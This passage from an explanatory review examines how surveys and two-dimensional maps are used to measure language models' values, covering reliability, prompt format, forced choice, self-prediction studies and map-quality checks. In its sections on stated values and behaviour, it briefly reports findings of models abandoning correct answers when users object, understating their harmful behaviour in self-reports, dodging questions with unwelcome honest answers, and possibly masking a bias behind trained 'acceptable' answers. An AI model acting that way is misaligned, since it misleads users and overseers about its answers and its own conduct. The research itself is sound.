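Stability concerns reliability, which means that repeated measurement gives the same result. The other premises concern validity, which means that a measurement captures what its users say it captures. Averaging repeated answers removes the random error that moves a model's dot from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't help if the answers measure something other than what the map's label says. GPT-4o scored 10 every time on whether homosexuality is justifiable (section 5), which is perfectly reliable but may or may not indicate how the model would advise a gay teenager.

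Poor reliability also limits validity. Suppose that two runs of a survey correlate at 0.5 and two runs of a behavioural test correlate at 0.8. Then the survey and the behavioural test can't be expected to correlate at more than √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, even if the survey measures exactly the trait that drives the behaviour.

### Changing the format

Khan and colleagues put their 180 opinion questions to the same five models in four formats. The options ran in ascending or descending order, and the model replied with either an option's number or its text. Changing the format doesn't change what a question means, but it often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on a scale from 0 to 1.

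That benchmark is easier to exceed than it sounds. Countries' averages can differ by small fractions of a step, while a single answer to a four-option question moves in steps of 0.33. If one answer in three moves one step in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.11. (The formula that Khan and colleagues print halves the difference between two equally large sets of answers, so a result of 0.11 would take two answers in three.) The study shows that two teams who lay out the same questionnaire differently could place the same model beside different countries. It doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because the order of options affects people too and the study didn't measure by how much.

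Khan and colleagues also tested a hiring decision. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. The researchers varied whether the models rated the letters together or separately, how many points the scale had, whether the models gave reasons first, and whether they answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and 14 of the 24 combinations produced a statistically significant shift, when chance alone would produce about one. Some of the changes are substantive, since a career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably like different letters. Preferences about power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) hardly moved.

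*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that a model's World Values Survey results depend on whether it reasons before answering, and on whether it gives its most likely answer or a randomly sampled one. Depending on the set-up, a model can look closer to a population than it is, or further away. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and recorded the share in favour. Repeated results agreed with each other less well than resampled human surveys, which correlate at 0.66 to 0.84. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because their prompts varied while the human respondents all answered the same questions.

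*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for stability. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to calculate a score, or utility, for each outcome. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, across different phrasings and option labels, and with or without pages of unrelated software code before the question.

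Both results can be true because the outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Any format will rank the kayak higher, so the correlation over all the outcomes can stay high even when similar outcomes swap ranks. A shift that affects every score equally also leaves the correlation unchanged. Large differences between answers therefore seem to persist when the format changes, but a claim about which country a model is nearest to depends on small differences.

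### From a few questions to the rest

Ten questions leave out most of what an auditor might want to know, even if the answers are stable. Khan and colleagues tested whether a few dimensions of culture can represent the rest, using a 24-question survey that scores psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions. The models answered on behalf of 65 countries, and a clustering program grouped the countries by all six scores. The researchers then repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions. The new groups matched the original ones little better than chance when only a few dimensions were used, but agreement rose above 0.8 with most of the six, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

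Part of that rise is automatic, because five of the six dimensions already contain most of the information used to form the original groups. A stricter test would use some dimensions to predict only the others.

Real survey data from the same countries gave much the same pattern, so it isn't unique to language models. Two cultural dimensions predict the others poorly for Japan as well as for GPT-4o. The models were also answering as citizens of named countries, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far a model's ordinary answers generalise.

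There is some evidence that people's answers to the map questions generalise to other questions. Abels and colleagues used respondents' answers to the map questions to improve predictions of national averages on 35 others (section 6). This may not hold for models, because their progressive answers may be mostly about issues such as social tolerance (section 6). If so, a map that relies heavily on those issues would make their progressive leaning look much broader than it is.

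### The neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues allowed only two replies, A or B. They asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted utilities to the choices with this formula:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries. The researchers concluded from these that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

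They expressed such gaps as exchange rates, which can make a small preference look large. Utility rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lives, as a × ln(lives) + b. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by some gap, then e^(gap/a) lives in one country equal one life in the other. With a = 0.5 (an invented figure), a gap of 0.35 gives an exchange rate of about 2 to 1, and a gap of 0.7 gives about 4 to 1.

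Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and the same 11 countries, using two rating scales. The four-point scale forced the model to favour one side, and its answers again produced a ranking of countries. The five-point scale added "no preference" in the middle, which GPT-4o chose in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored exactly 0.50. A map whose axes showed how much the model valued each country's citizens would make it look strongly opinionated on the first scale and perfectly impartial on the second.

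A paper by Mazeika and colleagues, published before this experiment, contains a partial answer to it. They argue that models can express indifference even when forced to choose, by picking the same letter in both orders of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked A in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, so a truly indifferent model would produce no ranking. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues add that utilities fitted to random answers predict 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o.

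This is a good reply to the charge that forced choice creates rankings out of nothing, but it doesn't explain why the ranking vanished when GPT-4o could say "no preference". The model may have only a slight preference, too weak to report unless it is forced to choose. Or it may have a real bias and have learned in training that the acceptable answer is to value all lives equally. More survey questions won't show which explanation is right. The Center for AI Safety still uses forced choice for its 2026 dashboard, which counts a pair as a tie if the model's choice changes when the order of the options is reversed.

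A neutral option can also make a survey more informative. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much more closely when the models could decline to rank a pair of values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because the model no longer had to guess when ranking values it barely distinguished.

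When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers dropped neutral answers, which left little to compare. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of the pairs, only 12 remain for ranking all 16 values.

### Whose opinion is the model giving?

Tao and colleagues asked models for the answers of "an average human being". A model could respond with its best estimate of what people think or with a leaning of its own. A dot beside Finland could therefore mean that the model is mistaken about humanity or that its values resemble those of Finns. The map doesn't show which, and a developer would correct a factual error differently from a value.

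*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* much more clearly measures models' knowledge of populations, because Daryani and colleagues asked what share of a population would choose each answer. Even their prompt that named no country asked about "a population of adults", so the distances they report for it (section 6) don't measure how far the models' own values are from those of any country.

Naming a country moved the models' answers by 0.39 to 0.55 units on average, about as far as a typical country is from the centre of the map. Of the 40 countries, the models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09. Their mapped answers for Iran show what they have learned about how Iranians answer surveys, rather than values the models hold.

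A model's own leanings could still affect its estimates. If it mixed a fixed share of its own view into every country's answers, all the countries would move towards one point and lie closer together than in the survey. Claude's estimates fit this pattern on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, where they were spread only 65% as widely as the real positions. GPT's estimates leaned towards self-expression (section 6) but were not significantly closer together than the real positions, which looks more like a general misjudgement of people.

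Researchers can instead ask for the model's own view. *Value Leakage* (2026) has models rate activities from 0 to 100 and tells them to give their own preferences. This makes it clear that the question is about the model. But a model can answer in the first person and still be describing how AI assistants usually talk about themselves.

### Do stated values show in behaviour?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are about the particular model at all. They measured nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The models then predicted their own rates, and the researchers correlated predictions with measurements across the conditions of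 each test:

| What the question included | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The predictions were reliable, in that repeating the questions gave similar answers, but they had almost no validity as self-descriptions. When shown the exact items, a model predicted its own behaviour no better by answering about itself than by answering about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better. Self-reports also understated harmful behaviour, by 0.15 on average compared with answers to the same question about AI agents in general. The version closest to a value survey, which asked about a conflict between the model's stated values, gave a correlation of only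 0.09.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, including lives saved in different countries, and the rankings fitted to their choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

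A panel of other language models compared the entries without being told which outcome was at stake. The panel chose the entries written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so there was no detectable effect. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the tasks did leave room for better work.

Comparing the quality of a model's work for different causes is a demanding test of whether it has values, because developers train models to work hard whether or not they care about the cause, much as a conscientious translator would. The purpose of the work did matter in extreme cases. When the sponsor planned to fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no stated cause.

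Stated preferences are better at predicting what a model recommends. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied models' preferences between entities. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared value rankings with behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another in simulated conversations. The rankings matched the behaviour of most models, though only on a small set of comparisons. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally didn't change whether it refused them.

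These results may be mixed because a model's preferences affect its choices between things it has ranked, but have little influence when a preferred outcome is only a reward for doing something else. If so, a model's answer about the importance of God may help predict its religious advice but be of little use in predicting how it writes code. *Value Leakage* found that how long models persist in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money, which doesn't fully fit this explanation. Preferences may affect persistence but not writing quality.

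Models may also have leanings that a value survey doesn't cover. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied how models choose to spend their time and found strong, stable preferences, many of which developers don't seem to have trained on purpose. Models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of economic games, when no later moves could complicate the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model kept for itself.

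Few of these studies test exactly what a map needs, but the design of *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) comes close. For each scenario, a model first marks which of Schwartz's ten values its advice to the user should encourage or discourage, then writes the advice. Both steps can be scored on the same ten values that Zhang and colleagues mapped, so a map could show two dots for each model, one for the values it endorses and one for the values its advice expresses.

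Blandfort and Pawar's correlations compare situations within one model, whereas a map compares different models. A model's answers might not predict when it will give in to a user, even if it belongs to a group of models that give in more often than others. To validate a map axis, researchers would have to show that models further along it behave differently on average. With 25 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and higher if several of the models came from the same developer and behaved alike.

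## Checks that test a map against the full data

Better survey questions don't help if the map distorts the answers. Anyone with the answer vectors can measure that distortion by comparing the map with the full space, regardless of what the answers mean. Most checks give one number for the whole map, but an auditor usually wants to know how accurately it places two or three particular dots.

### False and missing neighbours

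A false neighbour is a model whose dot is close to another's although their answer vectors are not close. A missing neighbour has a similar answer vector but a distant dot. Trustworthiness measures the damage from false neighbours, and continuity the damage from missing ones. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives formulas for both:

trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (rank in the full space − k), summed over false neighbours

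continuity = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (rank on the map − k), summed over missing neighbours

Here n is the number of points and k is the number of neighbours the analyst checks for each point. A point's nearest neighbour has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The fraction in front keeps the scores between 0 and 1.

Five invented models lie on a one-dimensional map, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 4, D at 9 and E at 11. B differs from the other four by 6 in a direction that the map leaves out. With k = 1, the fraction is 2/(5 × 6) = 1/15. The dot nearest to A is B, but in the full space C is 4 away from A and B is √(1² + 6²) = 6.1 away. B therefore ranks second among A's neighbours, which adds 1 to the sum. B is also the dot nearest to C, but it ranks third in the full space, which adds 2. B, D and E have the right nearest neighbours on the map, so trustworthiness is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. A and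 C are each other's nearest neighbours in the full space but only second nearest on the map. Each adds 1, so continuity is 1 − 2/15 = 0.87.

B's own neighbour doesn't lower these scores, because A is the model nearest to B both on the map and in the full space. The map shows them 1 apart instead of 6.1, but the scores use only ranks. If B's hidden difference were 60, trustworthiness would fall to 0.60. Moving B even farther away wouldn't change that, because B would already rank last.

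A score of 0.80 is also less impressive than it looks, because with k = 1, dots placed at random would score 0.5 on average. De Bodt and colleagues consider quality scores useful for comparing maps but hard to interpret on their own, because the best score a flat map of the data could reach is usually unknown. Van der Hoorn and colleagues add that the result depends on k, and it isn't clear whether k should match the perplexity or number of neighbours used to draw the map.

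*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization of high dimensional data* (2023) treats trustworthiness as the more important score, especially for small k. This suits an auditor, because a false neighbour could lead them to approve an untested replacement model, while a missing one would at worst lead to an unnecessary test.

### Distances and groups

A rank correlation compares the order of all the pairs by distance on the map with their order in the full space, as Chari and Pachter did for cell types (section 2). For the ten pairs among the five models, the correlation is 0.84, or 0.37 if B's hidden difference is 60. The correlation is good at detecting a distorted overall layout, but even when it is 0.84, the closest pair on the map, A and B, is only the fourth closest in the full space.

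To check groups, the analyst can calculate the silhouette score from the answer vectors instead of the dots. This exposes groups that the projection has made tighter, but not groups that come from noise in the answers. If the analyst first spotted the groups on the map, the score will be too high because the vectors contain the same noise that drew the dots together. The analyst can avoid this by finding the groups with half of the prompts and scoring them with the other half.

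The two scores that van der Hoorn and colleagues use to check neighbour lists against labels (section 4) can be computed without a map. Precision is the share of a point's link strength that goes to its own group, and recall measures how much of the group the point is linked to. For the ten models in two groups of five from section 3, precision falls from 0.95 at perplexity 5 to 0.68 at perplexity 8. An analyst who saw the groups blur at perplexity 8 would know that the perplexity setting was the cause, not the step that placed the dots.

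### Which dots to doubt

Genomics researchers have developed tools that test each dot separately. One of them, scDEED, scores each cell by comparing its distances to its neighbours before and after the flattening. It then shuffles the data, draws the map again and rescores the cells to see what scores occur when there is no real structure to preserve. It flags a cell as dubious if its original score is low even compared with the shuffled scores. It can also choose settings for t-SNE or UMAP by finding the map with the fewest dubious cells.

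*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* measures how far a dot would jump if its data changed a little. A point that lies between two groups in the full data may be placed firmly inside one of them on the map, even though a small change would send it to the other. This test finds dots whose position looks more certain than it is, which scDEED's comparison of neighbours may miss.

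Both tools were designed for thousands of cells, and with only 25 models they have few neighbours to compare. On an orthogonal PCA map, it is better to calculate exactly how much of each model's answer vector the map hides. In section 2's example with four questions, models A and C are both 2 from the average person in the full space. C's dot is also 2 from the centre of the map, so nothing about C is hidden, but A's dot is at the centre, so the map hides everything that distinguishes A from the average person. Printing the hidden length beside each dot would warn readers about A.

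### Can a bad map score well?

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, made bad maps on purpose. They trained a neural network to rearrange the dots in ordinary maps of six datasets to raise a chosen score. On one map of handwritten digits, trustworthiness rose from 0.76 to 0.91 while the readable patterns disappeared. Telea's slides on the same work, *What is a good projection* (2025), show a t-SNE map that scores 0.99 on both trustworthiness and continuity. The deliberately worsened version still scores 0.98 and 0.97, although the overlap between true and mapped neighbours (Jaccard similarity) fell from 0.37 to 0.13.

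The formula shows how this can happen. With 5,000 points and k = 7, if all seven of every point's nearest dots are wrong and each ranks 107th in the full data, trustworthiness is still 1 − 2 × 100/9,978 = 0.98. A rank of 107 is close to the top of a list of 5,000, so the error barely lowers the score. This effect is smaller in a set of 25 models.

Scores based on distances were harder to inflate, and often fell when the neighbour scores rose. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend using several unrelated scores together. They consider a low score a good reason to reject a map, but don't think a high score is enough to accept one.

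Tuning a map to a score is a mild version of the same procedure, though researchers don't normally mean to sabotage their own maps. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, studied how language models represent emotions internally. They trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of emotions based on a model's internal activity, and used the classifiers' accuracy as the distance between the emotions. For each layer, they drew UMAP maps with 3 to 12 neighbours and kept the one with the highest trustworthiness score.

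The advantage of choosing UMAP's neighbour setting by trustworthiness is that this score doesn't reward the result the researchers hoped for, which was that emotions would be arranged by pleasantness and intensity, as in human ratings. The tuned UMAP maps matched the human ratings in 41 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 10 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Classical multidimensional scaling, which has no neighbour setting to tune, matched them in 36 and 17 layers respectively, so tuning didn't consistently produce the pattern.

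The highest of ten scores may be partly luck, in which case it overstates how good the chosen map is. Tuning can also make a comparison unfair. Choi and Weber tuned another method, Isomap, to maximise trustworthiness, then compared its trustworthiness with that of classical scaling. In two dimensions, Isomap did no better despite this advantage. In one dimension, it scored 0.155 higher for Gemma and 0.099 higher for Mistral, though some of that lead may come from the tuning. Choosing the setting on one half of the data and reporting the score on the other half would remove the advantage.

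### Comparison with shuffled data

In a null comparison, the researcher removes the structure in question from the data and repeats the whole analysis. For a PCA map fitted to models, one way to remove it is to shuffle each question's answers among the models, independently of the other questions. Each question keeps the same spread of answers, but any remaining correlation between questions is due to chance.

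In small samples, chance correlations alone can let PCA's first two directions capture a large share of the variance. With 25 models and ten unrelated questions, they would typically capture roughly 40%, so a map that captured 45% would be little better than one made from shuffled answers. Buyl and colleagues' 66% is a stronger result, since 19 models and 61 unrelated tags would give less than a quarter.

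If a map beats those made from shuffled answers, the answers to different questions are correlated, but the models don't necessarily form groups. To test for groups, the analyst needs to compare the real models with artificial ones drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and correlations. If the same clustering program finds groups with equally high silhouette scores in that cloud, the groups it finds among the real models are not evidence of a gap between them.

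Shuffling different parts of the data tests different things. Choi and Weber shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times to test whether the match with human ratings could be due to chance. They separately shuffled the distances between emotions to test whether the main direction stood out. It did in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, compared with about two expected by chance. Neither test measures how much flattening the data to two dimensions distorts it.

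### Drawing an uncertainty region

Value maps usually show a model as a single point, but an analyst can estimate how much that point depends on the prompts. Suppose a model has answered ten questions under 30 wordings of the instruction. The procedure, known as bootstrapping, is as follows:

1. Draw 30 wordings at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and keep the ten answers from each wording together.
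2. Average the answer vectors and project the average onto the map's fixed axes.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and draw an outline around the central 95% of the resulting dots.

If the positions from single wordings have a standard deviation of 0.6 map units in every direction (an invented figure), the region is roughly a circle with a radius of 2.45 × 0.6/√30 = 0.27. That radius measures the uncertainty in the model's average position. A circle that held 95% of the single wordings would have a radius of 2.45 × 0.6 = 1.5. The larger circle matters more for predicting how the model will respond to a particular user, because each user writes one prompt at a time.

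The analyst can resample the questions the same way but must also recalculate the countries' positions, since a new set of questions moves every dot. On an axis with five questions, each question will be missing from about a third of the draws. If the region grows a lot, the position depends on one or two questions. The survey's designers didn't pick the ten questions at random from all possible questions about values, so even this region doesn't account for everything the map leaves out.

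Two models' regions can overlap even if the difference between the models is reliable, because a change of tone can move both dots together (section 6). An analyst comparing two models should therefore draw the same wordings for both each time and record the difference.

### Comparing whole tables of distances

Researchers can also compare two sets of distances without drawing a map. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, did this to find out whether countries that a language model represents as similar also have people with similar values. They gave three models scenarios set in named countries, recorded each model's internal state just before it answered, and averaged those states for each country. They measured the distance between the averages for each pair of countries. They also calculated distances between the same countries using 33 World Values Survey questions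 and the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

The 43 countries covered by both sources make 903 pairs. The rank correlation between the survey distances and the model distances was .34 for Llama-3.1-8B, .28 for Gemma-3-12B and .52 for Qwen-3.5-27B. If the distances follow a bell curve, a pair of countries that is closer than another pair in the survey is also closer in the model about 59% of the time at a correlation of .28, and about 68% of the time at .52. Chance would give 50%.

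The 903 pairs aren't independent, because each country appears in 42 of them. Arif and colleagues therefore shuffled the country names on one table 2,000 times, moving each country's whole row and column together. At most one shuffle in 2,000 gave a correlation as high as the real one. They also removed the effect of geography, since neighbouring countries tend to be alike in both tables, and the correlations fell only to .25, .23 and .44.

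The researchers had decided in advance which layer of each model to use. If they had instead picked the layer with the highest correlation, the results would have been .51, .53 and .54, and Qwen's large lead would have disappeared. Tables of distances avoid the distortion of a flat map, but researchers still have to make choices, such as which layer to use, that can change the conclusion.

These correlations describe how models represent countries, not which values the models themselves express. To apply the method to values, an auditor could correlate the distances between models' survey answers with the distances between the values in their written advice. A single correlation for the whole table could still be high even if one model were badly misplaced. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Arif and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors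 but ignores their lengths, so a country that departs slightly from the average can count as identical to one that departs strongly in the same direction.

### Advice and practice

De Bodt and colleagues make 20 recommendations for using such maps. They advise against running regressions, clustering or any other analysis on the two-dimensional coordinates, because the map's distortions will carry over into the results. If a map is important to a paper's argument, the paper should report a measure of the map's quality, such as the variance explained or the share of nearest neighbours preserved. Colouring the dots by the answers to one question at a time can show which questions shape the layout.

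Tao and colleagues calculate their distances between models and countries from two-dimensional coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues do the same for their radius. The distances have a reasonable defence, because political scientists treat the two Inglehart-Welzel axes as scales in their own right. A distance on the map therefore correctly measures how much a model and a country differ on those two scales, but calling it the cultural distance between them is misleading. The radius has no such defence, because the axes of a UMAP map aren't scales of anything.

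Reviews of published work suggest that many researchers ignore such advice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 65% of them, the researchers compared several clusters on the map, and in 48% they gave meaning to its regions or axes. Some ran statistical tests on PCA coordinates. One team measured the radius of groups of brain images on a flat map made by a neural network and drew conclusions from the differences, much as Zhang and colleagues did with models. The review describes misuse as common but doesn't estimate an overall rate.

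Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that presented tools for analysing data visually. Of these papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection. Misuse of t-SNE and UMAP continued after well-known guides appeared in 2016 and 2019. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also misuses.

Jeon and colleagues count a use as misuse if the method doesn't suit the task, so their figures don't show how many conclusions were wrong. Experts also disagree about which tasks suit which method. Jeon and colleagues say t-SNE and UMAP are good for finding outliers, but both methods hid outliers in Bergam and colleagues' experiments (section 3). A researcher who followed the published guidance could still choose the wrong map for finding an unusual model.

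### An audit of one claim

Suppose a company reads from a map that model A is closer to country X than model B is, and plans to use A there. An auditor checks the claim. The numbers in this example are invented. Each axis is the sum of five standardised answers divided by √5, so its weight vector has length 1. The table shows each model's answer minus the country's average, in standard deviations of people's answers.

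| Question | A minus X | B minus X |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Respect for authority | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| National pride | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Abortion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Qualities for children | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Happiness | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust in people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Signing petitions | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Homosexuality | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| National goals | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first five questions form one axis and the last five form the other. A's differences add up to 0.5 on each axis, so its dot is √(0.5² + 0.5²)/√5 = 0.32 from the country's. B's differences add up to 2 and 3, so its dot is 1.61 from the country's and looks about five times as far away on the map as A's.

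The auditor then uses all ten differences to calculate the distances in the full space. A is 1.85 from the country and B is 2.00, so A is still closer, but only slightly. A's dot is near the country's mainly because its positive and negative differences cancel out.

Next, the auditor leaves out one question at a time. A stays closer to the country in nine of the ten cases, but without the question about homosexuality, A is 1.82 away and B is 1.20 away. B is closer on seven of the ten individual questions, and A on two. When the auditor resamples the ten questions, A is closer in only about 60% of the draws.

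The auditor also resamples the wordings of the instruction, using the same draws for both models. Suppose B's distance minus A's falls between −0.05 and 0.35 in the central 95% of draws. That range includes zero, so the wording alone could account for A's small lead. The auditor then asks both models 40 other World Values Survey questions and finds that B is closer to the country, at a distance of 4.3 compared with 5.1 for A.

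The auditor should reject the claim because the two models are about equally far from country X on the original ten questions, and B is closer on the wider set. A is much closer on whether homosexuality is justifiable. If that topic matters to the company's customers, the company should compare the two models' actual responses to people about it.
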